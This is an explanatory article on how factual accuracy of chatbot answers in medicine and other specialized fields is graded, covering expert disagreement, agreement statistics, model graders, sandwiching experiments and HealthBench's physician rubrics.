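# Grading factual accuracy in specialized fields when experts are scarce or disagree

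## Why specialized answers are hard to grade

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about medicine, law and science for a great many people. Grading an answer for factual accuracy means deciding whether its statements are true. The grader may be a specialist, a layperson, or another language model prompted or trained for the job (a model grader; researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge"). Almost anyone with a search engine and some patience can grade answers on everyday subjects, but few people can grade specialized ones. Their time is expensive, and they often disagree about whether the same sentence is true.

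A chatbot might write, "Adults with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate tablets once a day and need regular blood tests." The blood tests are right, but arthritis patients take the drug once a week. Some overdoses have been fatal. In its 2020 notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, counted 11 British reports since 2006 of serious poisoning after patients took weekly methotrexate daily by mistake.

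A layperson has no reason to question "once a day", which is how people take most tablets. The weekly rule is almost certainly in a model grader's training text, so the model would probably flag the sentence. Grading gets harder if the chatbot leaves out the disease and writes only that patients take methotrexate daily, because some cancer regimens do require daily doses. The claim is then true for some patients and dangerous for others. A rheumatologist knows the rule and how much the mistake matters, and would ask which patient the sentence is about. But trained professionals can still miss a breach of a rule they know. The MHRA traced dosing errors to every step of treatment, including prescribing and dispensing.

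A specialist can catch errors that a model developer misses. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, had scientists grade a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. One answer described how engineers tested a microphone array before putting it into service. A model developer marked the answer as lacking detail. The scientist also marked it as incomplete, but caught an error in the order of the tests as well.

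### What the grades are for

Developers use grades to compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. For HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and a model grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

Developers also use grades to monitor their models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the older o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied an August update to ChatGPT, gives error rates on three deliberately difficult sets of prompts, one of which contains medical, legal and financial questions. A model grader with web access checked the answers for factual errors. By its count, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower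 than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant.

In training, the developer uses grades as rewards, adjusting the model so that answers like the highly graded ones become more likely. Grading mistakes in a benchmark distort a comparison, but in training they can change the model, because training doesn't penalize errors that graders regularly miss.

### Scarce and narrow expertise

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited PhD students to check deep research reports, which are long, cited documents that an AI agent writes after searching the web or the scientific literature. One report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across technical papers. The researchers therefore sampled 40 claims from each report, but the project still took more than 400 expert-hours. At about $30 an hour,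 that came to more than $12,000, and practising physicians and lawyers cost far more than graduate students.

Paying experts solves only part of the problem, because their competence is narrow. In a pilot, specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and made more errors on reports about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An outsider would place both topics in the same field. Annotators who had moved on from a topic were less familiar with its newest papers, and professors often knew the fine details less well than current students. Annotators also became less attentive over long sessions. These problems may help explain why specialists working unaided in their own fields judged only 60.8% of a set of hidden test claims correctly.

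Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed studies in which people evaluated machine-written text and found that only 28% involved domain experts, according to Martin-Boyle and colleagues.

### Why two experts give different verdicts

An expert may simply miss an error, even one that involves no medical disagreement. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals to review passages from chatbot answers, most of which an earlier reader or a model grader had flagged. One passage listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The reviewing expert saw nothing wrong until reading the model grader's comment that ulcerative colitis, which is limited to the colon, does not typically cause them. The expert then changed the verdict to a major error and wrote, "I was initially wrong".

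Experts may also rely on different evidence. Another chatbot answer put the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis at 200–300% of the standard amount. A fact-checker called this an overstatement because, according to a children's hospital document, many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than their peers. A medical expert, answering from professional knowledge, wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake. Both marked the passage as containing a major error because it had other faults, so their disagreement about calories appears only in their comments.

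Two experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much imprecision to allow in an answer. In their instructions to annotators, Cecil and Freedman give "Normal body temperature is always 98.6F" as an example of misplaced certainty. One physician will fail that sentence for the word "always", and another will accept it as a harmless simplification.

Finally, the field may be unsettled, so that two careful, well-read experts reach different conclusions. This may account for less disagreement than one would expect. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked needed information, compared with 13% where the medicine was uncertain and 13% where nothing was uncertain. A missing detail probably lets each physician picture a different patient, as with the methotrexate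 sentence that leaves out the disease. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A second look can catch an oversight, shared sources can give experts the same evidence, and a written guideline can set a common threshold. In an unsettled field, no procedure will produce a single correct label, and a study that forces one misstates what is known. The cause is hard to identify in practice, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish a slip from a considered disagreement. Experts also do not reliably agree with themselves. In a study by Jackson and colleagues that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category.

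### Precision, recall and agreement

Precision and recall measure how well a grader finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the grader flags. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a grader flags 5, of which 4 are false. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. Overall accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. In this example, a grader who flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 claims but have a recall of zero.

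Recall is hard to measure because someone has to know about every error in the text. Researchers score graders against reference labels, the verdicts that a study treats as correct. They may create these labels by planting known errors in a text, or by collecting flags from many graders and having someone rule on the conflicts (adjudication). If the labels omit a real error, graders who miss it aren't penalized, and a grader who catches it is marked as raising a false alarm.

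Low recall can also distort the 60% improvement that OpenAI reported. Suppose the model grader raises no false alarms but catches only half of each model's errors. The true error rates are then double the reported ones, and the improvement is still 60%. But if the newer model's errors are harder to spot, the true improvement is smaller.

Where trusted reference labels do not exist, researchers often report how much graders agree with one another, which is different from how accurate they are. Two laypeople who both pass the methotrexate sentence agree perfectly and are both wrong. If every claim is either true or false and two graders split on 20% of them, their average error rate must be at least 10%, so disagreement does put a limit on accuracy. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because graders can make the same mistakes or copy each other. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues,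 second annotators from a slightly different specialty frequently deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more correct.

Raw agreement also looks impressive whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore use chance-corrected agreement. They take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement that random labelling at the graders' usual frequencies would produce, and divide by the most that could have remained after the subtraction:

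(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

or, in symbols, (O − E) / (1 − E). Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Borgohain and Mariathas, for instance, had three language models sort HealthBench criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. Observed agreement was 0.80 and expected agreement 0.65, so the result is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

Correcting for chance can drastically lower measured agreement. For Cecil and Freedman, pairs of medical experts reviewed 114 passages and gave the same verdict on 81% of them. But most of the passages were already suspect, and about 89% of the experts' verdicts were "error". Two people giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree on about 80% of passages, so the agreement score after correcting for chance is 0.05.

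That figure is Krippendorff's alpha. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC follow the same formula but estimate the agreement expected by chance differently. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own label frequencies, Krippendorff's alpha pools them, and Gwet's AC sets chance agreement low when one label dominates. Gwet's AC for the same 114 passages is about 0.76. The two figures could give readers very different impressions of how well the experts agreed, and neither measures whether the experts were right.

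### Sandwiching: testing whether non-experts can do the job

When specialists are scarce, other people might be able to grade well with AI help. Researchers usually test this with a design called sandwiching. They pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group works with the model or some other aid, without help from the experts. Researchers use the experts' judgments only to score the outcome.

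Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The motivating example was health advice. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had been trained on so much medical text that it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell that it was the best it could give.

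In an early trial, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*) asked participants to answer specialized exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Participants also had a five-minute limit to answer questions from the QuALITY benchmark about a story of about 5,000 words. They could question a chatbot freely.

| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
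|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, but worse than the experts. The trial was small, with four participants counted per task after the researchers excluded one exceptionally strong performer from each group. It was also less strict than the full design. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for anyone grading a truly open question. Participants' confidence also exceeded their accuracy. Their pooled answers to the MMLU questions were right 81% of the time at the highest confidence level.

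Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and suggested a less flattering explanation. People may have answered what they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, a strategy that beats either party alone without anyone detecting a false claim. The gain shrinks as models come to know nearly everything their users know. On MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, though longer conversations may also just reflect harder questions. In new experiments with GPT-4, the team found no overall advantage for the forms of help it tested, although reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong. Participants who checked the model's answers online grew more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

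Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software requirements and measures success by the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. This measure is reliable only if the experts are right, and specialists can miss errors in their own fields.

### Four ways to stretch expert time

Checking citations tests whether the cited source supports a claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. Huang and colleagues point out that many claims carry no citation and that a source may be outdated or disputed. Splitting an answer into atomic claims, short statements that a grader can check one at a time, makes it easier to catch a single wrong word in an otherwise correct paragraph. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, on the theory that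 each will expose the other's mistakes. Small expert panels keep specialists in charge and are meant to get more from each of them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 error types with three scientists and tried it with ten others. The list seemed to help those ten notice fabrications and citation errors that they had overlooked.

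## Errors in medical chatbot answers that first readers missed

Cecil and Freedman studied how many errors people miss when they label chatbot answers. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The questions imitate those of patients and parents, and range from symptoms to the cost of care. Three chatbots wrote the answers, and one of them, GPT-4.1, wrote 140 of them under instructions to include a factual error.

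Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers read the answers first. They rated each answer as a whole, then went through it passage by passage, marking statements that were false or conveyed the wrong level of certainty, risk or urgency. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.

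Most answers had two or more readers, who agreed that 1,741 passages made some claim. They unanimously passed 1,333 of these, unanimously marked six as wrong, and disagreed about whether the other 402 contained an error. So few agreed errors would be remarkable for three chatbots, especially since one was instructed to make mistakes.

GPT-5 then checked the passages as a model grader. Its prompt described errors as fairly rare and told it to be very confident before reporting one. The human readers' guidelines also told them to expect mostly accurate passages. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudicators:

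| Why the passage went to adjudication | Passages |
|---|---|
| Readers disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only the model grader flagged it | 389 |
| GPT-4.1 should have planted an error, but no reader flagged one and neither did the model grader | 35 |
| Readers flagged it and the model grader did not | 8 |

The method comes from research on search engines. Nobody can read an entire collection to find every relevant document, so the organizers of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, pool the top results from many search systems and have people judge only those. Most scoring methods then treat an unjudged document as irrelevant, as *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains. The equivalent assumption for chatbot answers is that a passage nobody flagged is correct.

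Two groups, both recruited through the online platform Prolific, judged all 834 passages. The 21 medical experts earned $130 an hour and relied on their professional knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers earned about $30 an hour and had to look for published evidence. Both groups saw the comments from readers and the model grader, but not who had written them. The experts found errors in 692 passages, found none in 120, and disagreed on 22 that two of them had judged. The fact-checkers found errors in 596, found none in 172, and disagreed on 66.

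### What the readers and the model grader missed

In about 70% of comparisons between a reader and a medical expert, the reader accepted something the expert called an error. In less than 3%, the reader flagged something the expert cleared. The model grader accepted something the expert called an error in about 21% of comparisons and flagged something the expert cleared in 7%.

Cecil and Freedman selected passages whose accuracy was disputed, so neither 70% nor 21% measures how often readers or the model would miss errors in ordinary answers. The pool includes 389 passages that the model flagged after readers had passed them, and only eight that readers flagged but the model passed. It leaves out roughly a thousand passages that every reader and the model passed. Most of those were presumably accurate, but some may contain errors that the readers and the model all missed.

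A fairer comparison adds back the undisputed passages and accepts the readers' unanimous verdicts on them. By that measure, an individual reader found 21% of the errors, and 87% of the reader's flags were correct. The model grader found 71% of the errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. If the fact-checkers' verdicts replace the experts', the reader found 20% of the errors and the model found 80%. Errors that nobody flagged still count as correct text, which tends to make all these percentages of errors found too high.

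The medical professionals among the first readers had the lowest recall, at 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. Cecil and Freedman gave the groups different passages and did not assign them at random, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that the professionals may have relied more on background knowledge, while the other two groups had to look for a source. If so, requiring readers to look things up may help them more than a medical qualification does.

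Ratings of whole answers were also a poor guide to the errors in them. Most answers that had three or more passages and received the highest possible rating contained an error in at least one passage. Some very short answers had errors in every passage, yet their most common rating was "fully accurate".

Many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgments, the experts reported a major error, meaning incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. But two features of the study probably make the readers seem worse at catching errors than they were.

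The expert adjudicators used a broader definition of error than the first readers. The readers' instructions said they did not need to verify references, while the experts' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. Among the passages that experts marked as wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had a comment about missing information, which was also outside the readers' passage-by-passage task. Some of these passages had other faults too, so it is unclear what share of the "missed" errors the readers were not asked to report.

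The comments also influenced the experts' judgments. An expert who saw no error, or who needed to do research before deciding, was then asked whether the passage was accurate *assuming the comments were correct*. After this question, the share of judgments reporting an error rose from 65% to 85%. About 12% of the initial judgments had been "needs research", and all but two of those became errors. Sometimes the expert learned something true from the comment, as with ulcerative colitis and greasy stools. But a persuasive false comment could also have added a false error to the reference labels. The model grader wrote about half the comments, so this step probably makes it look more accurate than it is.

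Even so, the experts' initial judgments suggest there were hundreds of errors, compared with the six that the readers had unanimously found. The experts could change those judgments after reading the comments, so the comments may have influenced the 65% figure too.

### How far the adjudicators agreed

The experts' agreement score of 0.05 comes from 114 passages. Both experts found an error in 90 passages, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22. They therefore agreed on 92 of the 114 passages, an observed agreement of 0.807.

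The two experts on each passage gave 228 verdicts in all. Of these, 2 × 90 + 22 = 202 were "error" and 2 × 2 + 22 = 26 were "no error". If someone drew two of the 228 verdicts at random, the probability that they would differ is

2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227) = 0.203

Expected agreement is then 1 − 0.203 = 0.797, and Krippendorff's alpha is

(0.807 − 0.797) / (1 − 0.797) ≈ 0.05

Pairing the verdicts at random would have produced about 23 disagreements, and the experts disagreed 22 times. When one expert found no error in a passage, the other agreed only 15% of the time (4 of the 26 "no error" verdicts), barely more than the 11% of all verdicts that were "no error". In this pool, one expert's "no error" verdict was almost useless for predicting the other's.

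The low alpha doesn't show that the experts were guessing, because graders have few chances to show they can tell good passages from bad ones when nearly every passage contains an error. The same 81% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.61 if the verdicts had been split evenly between "error" and "no error". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that Cohen's kappa tends to have this problem once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, and the share of "error" verdicts here is far higher. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval for alpha from −0.12 to 0.27. The experts never judged randomly chosen passages, so how often they would agree on those is unknown.

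The choice of measure also changes which group looks more consistent. Pairs of fact-checkers judged 203 passages and agreed on 67%, compared with 81% for the experts. But the fact-checkers' verdicts were less concentrated in one category, and the same calculation gives them an alpha of about 0.15, which is higher than the experts' alpha. Since 0.15 is well inside the experts' confidence interval, these data don't establish that either group was more consistent. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that Gwet's AC and kappa are not comparable, so readers can't judge the experts' 0.76 on Gwet's AC by the standards they use for kappa.

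The experts and fact-checkers agreed in 73% of comparisons. In one case where they disagreed, a chatbot had written that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A first reader objected that the infection is not known to cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no mention of these effects on the websites of major hospitals and ruled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert called it a possible complication for some people and accepted the answer. A rare aftereffect's absence from a hospital page that lists common symptoms is weak evidence against it, but the expert gave no source for the claim, and the dataset records both verdicts.

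### How incomplete labels make a good grader look bad

If Cecil and Freedman had skipped adjudication and kept only the passages on which all readers agreed, their reference labels would have covered 1,339 passages, with six errors. The model grader caught five of the six, so its recall would have been 83%. But it also flagged a few hundred passages that the readers had unanimously passed, all of which would have counted as false alarms. Its precision would have been 2%, and a developer choosing a grader on that basis would have rejected it. Measured against the adjudicated labels, its precision is 90%.

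Pooling helps, but it favours the graders whose flags go into the pool. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, without sending the new flags to adjudicators. Against the experts' labels, median precision fell from 90% to 82% and recall from 71% to 67%. The grader was the same, but any passage that had never gone to adjudication was treated as correct, so flagging it counted as a false alarm. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had contributed nothing to the pool, scored 83% precision and 59% recall. Other new models tested on this dataset will probably face a similar handicap, and a grader that finds unusual errors could face a larger one.

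Models also miss errors that people catch. The original GPT-5 run passed 173 passages that the experts marked as wrong. Models do worse on cultural errors. *JuICE* (2026) used a similar pool-and-check method on 1,050 answers about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models looked for cultural and linguistic errors in each answer, and native speakers then checked every flag. No model in the later tests found more than 48% of the errors people had found. One answer used the scent of jasmine to make a city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate that scent with funerals and ceremonies.

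### Checking another medical dataset

Cecil and Freedman also tried their method on labels other researchers had published. In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and mark the errors in 540 chatbot answers. Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 grader on this dataset and gave medical experts 124 passages where the grader disagreed with the published labels.

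| Passages in dispute | Experts found an error | Experts found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader flagged, MedExpert did not (65) | 51 (78%) | 14 |
| MedExpert flagged, model grader did not (59) | 32 (54%) | 27 |

The experts upheld a larger share of the model's flags than of the original clinicians' flags. They also confirmed 32 errors that the model had missed, so neither the model nor the clinicians would have been enough alone.

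One answer in MedExpert described mild bleeding as normal after amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus. The model grader flagged this because vaginal bleeding is a reason to contact a clinician. The expert agreed and called the error major. Another passage wrongly described the patient's feet as being in stirrups during the procedure, an error the expert considered minor.

MedExpert's clinicians may have had good reason to leave the stirrups unmarked, since their dataset focuses mainly on clinical harm. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which reuses the dataset, reports that the clinicians graded even omissions from mild to life-threatening. Cecil and Freedman applied a broader definition of error and warn against treating their check as an audit of MedExpert by its own standard. Their experts also saw the model's comments, which carries the same risk of undue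 influence. And because the 124 passages are only a selection of disputed ones, we can't infer from the 78% how many errors the whole dataset misses. The bleeding advice is harder to excuse, since it could lead a patient to ignore a warning sign.

### Testing graders with errors of graded severity

Researchers can get around incomplete labels by planting errors, because they know where those errors are. Planted errors can also test human graders, and a later section describes a project that scored experts on hidden planted claims. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test whether an automatic grader's score falls steadily as an answer gets worse.

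They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, along with reference answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer to produce an accurate version, A0. Software then picked out the factual details in A0 and set aside any that shared important words with the question. The model ranked the rest by importance. The software kept roughly the top 80% and divided them into four groups, each mixing more and less important details. The model then replaced one group at a time with plausible falsehoods, keeping the earlier errors, to produce versions A1 (the fewest errors) through A4 (the most).

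In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A2 changes the year to 1781. A3 changes the description of the Fourth of July holiday to "an unofficial event", and A4 has the colonies breaking free of Spanish rule.

To check the planted errors, the team had a human expert write corrupted versions for 20 of the questions. Two evaluators compared these with the model's versions without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of the 80 comparisons, their combined verdict was a tie. This supports using a model to write the errors, although the evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa of 0.11).

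The graders had access to the reference answer and scored all 500 versions. Some graders were language models that used a single prompt to give each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Others split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference. One of these was RAGAS, a popular evaluation tool, running on GPT-4o-mini. The rest used an open model to split the text and a small specialized model to decide whether the claims matched.

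The team measured success with two correlations between error level and score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how well they put the versions in the right order. A perfect grader would get −1 on both, because its scores would fall as errors accumulate.

| Grader | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, six models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
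| Claim comparison, RAGAS | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim comparison, two open models | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

The choice of language model does not fully explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both kinds of grader, and its Pearson correlation was −0.74 with a single prompt and −0.83 when it split the text for the specialized model. But the test favours methods that count claims, because its error levels are based on how many details are wrong. A five-point scale is also coarser than a score based on the share of matching claims.

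Counting wrong details is a poor measure of medical severity. Changing methotrexate from "once a week" to "once a day" alters only one detail, so it could count as the mildest level of error even though it could kill a patient. Gharsallah and colleagues also used general-knowledge questions and gave every grader a correct answer to compare against, which specialized work often lacks. Their experiments date from 2025, and the models were small or mid-sized even then, so current graders would probably score higher. The planted errors may also differ from the ones chatbots make on their own.

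In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted clinical errors in chatbot answers and found that scores based on rubrics, including physicians' rubrics, often did not change.

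## HealthBench: rubrics from 262 physicians, applied by a model

One likely reason those scores did not change is that a rubric rewards or penalizes only what its writers thought to include. Developers still use rubrics because a model grader can apply a physician's written criteria to every later answer to the same question, whereas a physician grading without a rubric has to start again with each answer.

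HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is probably the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model under test replies to the last message in each. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on the benchmark. It has 48,562 unique criteria, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench* page.

### How an answer earns points

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer does, and negative ones describe faults. The original model grader was GPT-4.1. An answer's score is

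points from all criteria met / total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* guide, part of an open-source library of AI tests, illustrates this with an invented rubric. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. Here is that rubric applied to two hypothetical answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
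|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about doses | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 22) | | 14 | 12 |

Answer A scores 64% and Answer B scores 55%. Answer A contains made-up medical information and everything in Answer B is true, but Answer B scores lower because it is less complete. A second fabrication would not lower Answer A's score further, since the grader can mark the criterion as met only once. The deduction would also be the same whether the fabrication was harmless or dangerous.

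HealthBench's real criteria are similarly mixed. According to Inspect Evals, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context (such as asking for missing information), 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A HealthBench score therefore measures the general quality of an answer, and factual accuracy is only one part of it.

The weights are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one point above another and did not link their criteria to graded medical evidence. GAPS generates its criteria from clinical guidelines instead. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, keeps physician-written criteria, with 30 for each case, but gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them.

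### How the model grader compares with physicians

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. Physicians also agreed on 34 "consensus criteria" for important behaviours that recur across conversations, and OpenAI used these to test its grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that, in the data from that test, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. About 94% of cases had exactly two physician graders.

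OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always chose "met" would score 0.87 on "met" and zero on "not met", an average of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

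GPT-4.1 matched physicians in that it predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would. This is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If two physicians had graded every case and disagreed at that rate, scoring one against the other would give a macro F1 of about 0.68. A grader that was right on every unanimous case would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on its verdicts on the disputed ones. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 to a limit set by physicians' disagreement. By this rough estimate, that limit is well above 0.709, so GPT-4.1 must also have contradicted physicians on some cases where they agreed.

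The test provides little evidence of whether GPT-4.1 detects a wrong dose. It covers only the consensus criteria, and models classified about 70% of these as normative, meaning that they concern what a good answer should do rather than a checkable fact.

Graders with similar results on this test won't necessarily produce similar benchmark scores either. Inspect Evals tried three other graders, found no significant difference between them, and kept GPT-4o mini. With that grader, o3 scored 50.5% on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with 60% in OpenAI's paper. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in the paper. Small samples and differences in setup may explain part of these gaps.

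### Where the physicians disagreed

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' judgments to look for the causes of disagreement. They first divided the variation in the met/not-met labels into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician (some are stricter than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The low figure for physicians means that a few unusually harsh or lenient graders are not the main cause of disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven biggest outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

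The 81.8% is easy to misread as the share of disagreement that comes from individual cases. It is a share of the variation in labels, and labels also vary because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Chance-corrected agreement gives a rough way to separate the two. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, and random verdicts with the same frequencies would agree on 64.6%:

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

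About 36% of the variation therefore comes from differences that physicians agree exist between cases, and about 64% comes from physicians judging the same case differently. The criteria account for 15.8 points of the first part, and physicians' general strictness accounts for 2.4 points of the second. The remaining 81.8% consists of about 21 points of agreed differences between answers and 61 points of disagreement.

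Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed disagreement directly but couldn't explain most of it. The criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. HealthBench's labels for themes and types of criteria barely reduced the 81.8%. No two medical specialties differed significantly. A physician's specialty didn't seem to matter either, but the researchers had to guess it from the cases each physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

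They then tried to predict which cases would split, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Simple features such as answer length scored 0.58, and a numerical representation of the full text's meaning scored 0.485, no better than guessing. If these results hold more widely, a developer can't easily identify the disputed cases in advance and send only those to extra experts.

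### How much of the disagreement is reducible

Missing information was one of the few factors clearly linked to disagreement between physicians. HealthBench's physicians tagged missing context and ambiguous wording as "reducible" uncertainty, and unsettled medicine as "irreducible". The disagreement rates given earlier were 28% with reducible uncertainty and 13% with none. These correspond to odds of 0.280/0.720 = 0.389 and 0.132/0.868 = 0.152, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty. For irreducible uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25.

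These tags explain only about 3% of the variation, but better questions might reduce disagreement by more than that figure suggests. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of the 8,526 tagged cases. If disagreement in the missing-context group fell to the level of the group with no uncertainty, the overall rate would drop to about 13%, nearly a third lower.

Nobody has tested this by adding the missing details and asking physicians to grade again. The 2.55 is also a raw comparison that doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about seeking context, so some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing details. HealthBench also deliberately leaves context out of some conversations to see whether the chatbot asks for it. Adding that context might make grading more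 consistent, but those conversations would no longer test whether the chatbot asks.

The null result for unsettled medicine also applies only to physicians' judgments of whether an answer met a criterion, not of which treatment was best. Two physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer should have called the evidence uncertain. They might disagree much more if they had to mark each medical claim as true or false.

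Physicians disagreed on 13% of cases even when the conversation was clear and the medicine was settled. Some of this disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on how often pathologists change their own diagnoses, that such inconsistency could make up 20–40% of the unexplained variation. They could not measure it because no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. The evidence supports the claim that some of the disagreement, perhaps a substantial minority, could be reduced, but not that most of it could.

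### When model graders match clinicians

Model graders have done best on narrow tasks with clear rules and the relevant evidence supplied. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently labelled each of 1,285 real exchanges and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help if needed. The model grader received the approved clinical guidance, worked examples and rules for borderline cases. It first assessed whether the question was within the chatbot's scope, then whether the chatbot had handled it properly.

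The grader and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1% of exchanges, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.852. The grader caught 322 of the 357 responses that physicians considered incorrect. It also rejected 50 responses that physicians had accepted, half of them for not being complete or specific enough. "Incorrect" covered incomplete answers and needless emergency referrals as well as false statements, so the 90% recall doesn't measure the share of factual errors the grader would catch.

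The chatbot and the grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the grader may miss errors that the chatbot tends to make. The physicians may have missed errors too, as first readers often do.

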